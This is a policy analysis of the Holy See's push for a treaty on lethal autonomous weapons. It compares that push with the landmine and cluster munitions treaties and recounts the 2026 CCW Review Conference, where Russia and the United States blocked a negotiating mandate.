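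Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from the landmine treaty, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See ‘deeply concerned’ by withdrawals from international weapons treaties*. All five countries border Russia, which has signed neither treaty.

Balestrero discussed self-defence in another *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero* (2025), delivered to the parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 16 September. He accepted that states may legitimately protect their sovereignty, but said the right of self-defence "is not absolute" and that states must limit their forces to what is strictly necessary. A Baltic government could accept that principle and still argue that mines are strictly necessary with Russia next door. It could argue the same for autonomous drones if it had too few soldiers. Calling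 a treaty a moral commitment gives its members a reason to stay in it, but does not restrain a neighbour that never joined.

### Military spending

In both 2025 speeches, Balestrero called world military spending, which had passed 2.7 trillion dollars in 2024, a "grave imbalance and even scandal" compared with the little that goes to people in need. In his 2023 landmine speech, he said it was unacceptable to put enormous resources and research into deadlier weapons instead of making prostheses more adaptable and affordable for victims. Vatican News (2024) reported that he repeated the Holy See's old proposal for a global poverty fund financed from military budgets in a July 2024 speech on nuclear weapons.

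This is an argument against armaments in general and gives no special reason to single out autonomy. It could even support the case for autonomous weapons, since a defence ministry may want them because they are cheaper than crews and soldiers.

### Objects and functions

The comparison with landmines and cluster munitions is weakest on what a treaty would ban. The treaties on those weapons prohibit objects that officials can describe, count and destroy, whereas autonomy is something a weapon does. A drone flown by remote control in the morning might select its own targets in the afternoon after a software update. There is no separate stockpile to destroy, and an inspector could not tell the difference from outside.

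The landmine treaty also depends partly on function, so the contrast is not complete. It bans mines that a victim sets off but permits similar devices that a soldier detonates by command. This distinction is the most useful precedent for the Holy See, and it fits Balestrero's March request for rules that vary with a system's degree of autonomy.

The cluster munitions treaty, which Balestrero urges every state to join, is a more awkward model. Article 2 exempts certain munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other safeguards, each submunition can "detect and engage a single target object". The negotiators treated automatic target detection as a way to spare civilians. On this point they had less in common with Balestrero than with people who think machines can make war less indiscriminate.

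## Can a body that works by consensus produce the treaty the Holy See wants?

The CCW can produce a treaty on autonomous weapons only if Russia and the United States allow it, and they did not at the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. The Holy See had asked the conference for a binding treaty, a moratorium, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The parties instead gave their experts two more years to draft an instrument and did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The outcome intensified an old dispute over whether supporters of a treaty should negotiate it elsewhere.

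### Inside or outside the CCW

Reaching Critical Will and the British advocacy group Article 36 want a forum that a few military powers cannot block. After the 2024 annual meeting, Varella wrote that consensus was "being used to block progress" on autonomous and incendiary weapons. In another forum, willing states could set a deadline, vote on the text and let others join later.

Many governments prefer the CCW because the main military powers belong to it. Japan told the UN in May 2024 that rules would be effective only if states made them by consensus and the countries with advanced technology took part, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). But Japan also preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones, so its support for the forum did not extend to the Holy See's treaty. Brazil, which wants a treaty, accepted the point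 about membership in 2024 but warned against using it to excuse indefinite delay.

The argument from membership is weaker than it sounds, because a CCW protocol binds only the parties that join it. The United States could let a protocol pass and then not join it, leaving its weapons as unregulated as they would be under a treaty that other states wrote elsewhere. The CCW's real advantage is that military powers are more likely to join a treaty they helped to write, but helping to write it also lets them remove whatever they dislike.

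Even campaigners had not given up on the CCW before the conference. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* urged the parties to mandate negotiations there. That same month, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called the conference "the clearest path available", as Silverman reported.

### How states banned landmines and cluster munitions

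Both treaties Balestrero most often defends came from talks outside the CCW, after its parties had failed to agree on a ban.

In May 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on mines, but armies could still lay anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote a draft, and states negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted an exception for Korea and more time to comply. The other states refused, and the United States had no veto. In December, 122 states signed the treaty. The Holy See signed with them and ratified in February 1998.

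The Holy See did more for the cluster munitions treaty. Before the CCW's Third Review Conference in 2006, it joined Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden in proposing a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The conference agreed only to further work by experts. Norway then opened separate talks in Oslo in February 2007, and the Holy See joined the small core group that steered them. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty. The Holy See signed and ratified it on 3 December 2008, the day it opened for signature.

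The CCW parties continued discussing their own protocol on cluster munitions until 2011. The United States supported the draft because it would have covered countries that held most of the world's stocks and had not joined the new treaty. About fifty states that wanted stricter rules used the consensus rule to block it, objecting that it would legitimise weapons the treaty banned.

More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, and its members have destroyed more than fifty million stockpiled mines. Russia, China and the United States did not join it or the treaty banning cluster munitions. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left the landmine treaty.

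The precedent fits autonomous weapons only in part. Mines were cheap and dozens of armies had them, so a treaty without the great powers still removed millions. If most autonomous weapons belong to a handful of countries that refuse to join, a similar treaty would remove few. It would achieve more if targeting software spread to cheap drones that any army could buy, because restraint by middle-sized states would then matter too.

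### What the Holy See has said about the forum

There is no record of Balestrero or any other Holy See representative proposing to move the talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW. In March 2024 he urged the CCW's own expert group to give priority to prohibition and regulation, according to Vatican News (2024).

The Holy See has also welcomed work done outside the CCW. In August 2024 Balestrero praised the attention to ethics at that April's Vienna conference. In New York that year, the Holy See supported the Secretary-General's call for negotiations "to conclude, by 2026" a binding instrument on weapons that work without human control. That call did not require states to use the CCW. The Holy See seems to care more about getting a treaty than about where it is negotiated, though it has put its requests on autonomous weapons to the CCW for more than a decade.

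### The experts finish their report

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its Dutch chair's remarks to the conference's preparatory committee the following week. InfoVaticana gives the date as 3 September, while Human Rights Watch (2026) says the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September. It is unclear whether the Holy See spoke at the preparatory committee.

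The report gave the CCW its first agreed description of the weapons. The experts described them as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target and cause death "without intervention by a human being operating the system". They excluded cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time of the strike.

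The description is still imprecise. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) called the report a significant breakthrough but pointed out that earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". The final wording only requires them to operate together. In a military network where any of a dozen sensors might supply the target, it could be impossible to know in advance which equipment is part of the weapon. A government that wanted to observe the Holy See's moratorium would have the same difficulty deciding what to stop developing.

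The experts also agreed that armies should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the kinds of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. Armies should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too readily.

Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down". The Red Cross complained in its working paper for the conference that the experts had only restated general principles of humanitarian law and had agreed on no specific prohibitions. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support, but the experts left it out.

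Even so, support for negotiations grew from the 42 parties that had declared themselves ready in September 2025 to more than 70 states a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

### Pope Leo's appeal and the Holy See's working paper

On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV told the conference's members that artificial intelligence "must be 'disarmed'" and asked the states meeting in Geneva to adopt concrete measures to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as reported in ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026). He argued that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. His argument is close to the Red Cross's case against unpredictable weapons.

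The Holy See then submitted a working paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10. After an introduction, its three parts cover human dignity, the need for "effective and self-aware human agency", and what states should do next.

Balestrero had already made much of the moral argument in his 2024 speeches. Payne (2026), in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, quotes a less familiar point, that peacemaking and reconstruction depend partly on how the two sides fought. An army that treats its victims as data may therefore make the war crueller and peace harder to build afterwards.

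The Holy See also warns that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could lead to rapid and uncontrollable escalation, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. If two armies stationed drones along a border and programmed them to return fire, one false reading could start a battle before an officer on either side looked at a screen. This is probably the best argument in the paper for persuading a military power, because it doesn't require agreement about human dignity and the danger grows when both sides have the weapons.

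The Holy See wants an immediate moratorium on the development and use of all lethal autonomous weapons while states negotiate a treaty. The treaty would prohibit those that target people, as well as any likely to cause "accidental human casualties", and regulate the rest. This proposal is narrower than the complete prohibition Jurkovič requested in 2018, and much closer to the two-tier approach in the experts' drafts.

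The ban on weapons that target people matches the Red Cross's proposal, but it is unclear whether it would cover a drone that hunts tanks with crews inside. The ban on accidental casualties could be much stricter than humanitarian law, which tolerates proportionate civilian deaths. If "accidental" covers civilians near a lawful target, the Holy See would forbid autonomous weapons in many attacks that the law now permits soldiers to make.

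The Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence. InfoVaticana says this body would supervise the development of autonomous weapons. In 2021 Putzer had described a more limited role for it, as a place for states to share scientific information for peaceful uses. Either the Holy See has since expanded the proposal or InfoVaticana's summary is imprecise.

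None of the news reports describes Balestrero speaking at the conference. They quote the paper, which is in the Holy See's name. Its arguments are therefore official policy, but there is no basis for presenting them as a speech by him. The paper is dated Thursday 19 November, the fourth day of five, and by that evening delegations had already contested every important part of the draft mandate. The Holy See may have circulated the text earlier, but a paper that first reached other delegations that day had little chance of changing their instructions.

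### Five days in November

Three plans for the experts' next mandate were available before the conference opened. In the most ambitious, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days a year and a draft protocol in 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

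The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. It argued that governments could apply such a document immediately, without ratification, and revise it as technology changed. It also said that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Balestrero did not answer the point about civilians in his 2024 speeches.

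On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution asking the CCW parties to move to negotiations. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A year earlier, the General Assembly had only asked the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

None of this mattered to the consensus rule. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday 16 November, and the conference never adopted either an agenda or its rules of procedure. By midweek the campaign coalition counted supporters in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The bargaining over the mandate then moved behind closed doors, where its verbs and nouns weakened hour by hour, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

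- By Thursday evening, some delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft offered negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the verb and to the mention of prohibitions.
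- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, including that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. But Løvold's sequence of events fits the adopted text. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that also lists the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate. The conference's official last day was 20 November, but it closed in the early hours of 21 November.

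Under the decision, the experts are to produce an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", that specifies how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. They will consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days a year and report to the annual meeting of 2028. The timetable matches Schialer's plan, and ten days is what the United States wanted.

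The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this "a significant step forward", while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Switzerland had an interest in presenting the result as a success, but its claim has merit, because the 2023 mandate had covered only "elements" and the experts must now write the instrument itself. A mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's own initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. But the 2026 mandate does not use the word "convention" or "protocol", which would make clear that the experts are writing a treaty.

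### The decision against the working paper

| What the Holy See asked for | What the parties decided |
|---|---|
| A legally binding agreement | The experts will recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028 |
| A moratorium while states negotiate | Nothing |
| A ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Nothing |
| A ban on those likely to cause accidental casualties | Nothing |
| Regulation of other autonomous weapons | The parties endorsed the experts' elements as the basis for an instrument |
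| An international organisation for AI | Nothing |

The parties came closest to the Holy See on regulation, but the elements they endorsed serve accountability better than dignity. A commander can follow them by setting limits on the area, the hours and the types of target, and still let the weapon choose whom to kill. The Holy See wants to ban letting weapons choose human targets. The mandate does not prevent the experts from adding such a ban by 2028, but Russia would not accept even the word "prohibitions" in their instructions, and the group must adopt its report by consensus.

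The omission of a moratorium is the least surprising result, because none of the three main plans for the mandate was about halting development, and governments that wanted a treaty focused on the verb in the mandate. Crux (2026) reports that a Vatican representative had repeated the call for a moratorium as recently as February.

### Where else states could go

Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty will now have to pursue legal protections against these weapons "elsewhere". The General Assembly is the easiest place to start because it decides by vote. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that in December 2024 the Assembly had already ordered informal consultations in New York for 2025, open to campaigners. The Holy See has no vote in the Assembly, but it took part in the nuclear ban treaty negotiations that the Assembly launched in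 2017. It ratified the treaty that September, although no nuclear-armed state had joined the talks.

The 163 votes for the October 2026 resolution overstate the support for negotiating outside the CCW, because the resolution asked the CCW parties to negotiate, and some governments that voted for it might not join talks elsewhere. Separate talks would also need a government to lead them, as Canada did on mines and Norway on cluster munitions. Austria is an obvious candidate because it hosted the Vienna conference and backed the one-year plan. The CCW experts next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027.
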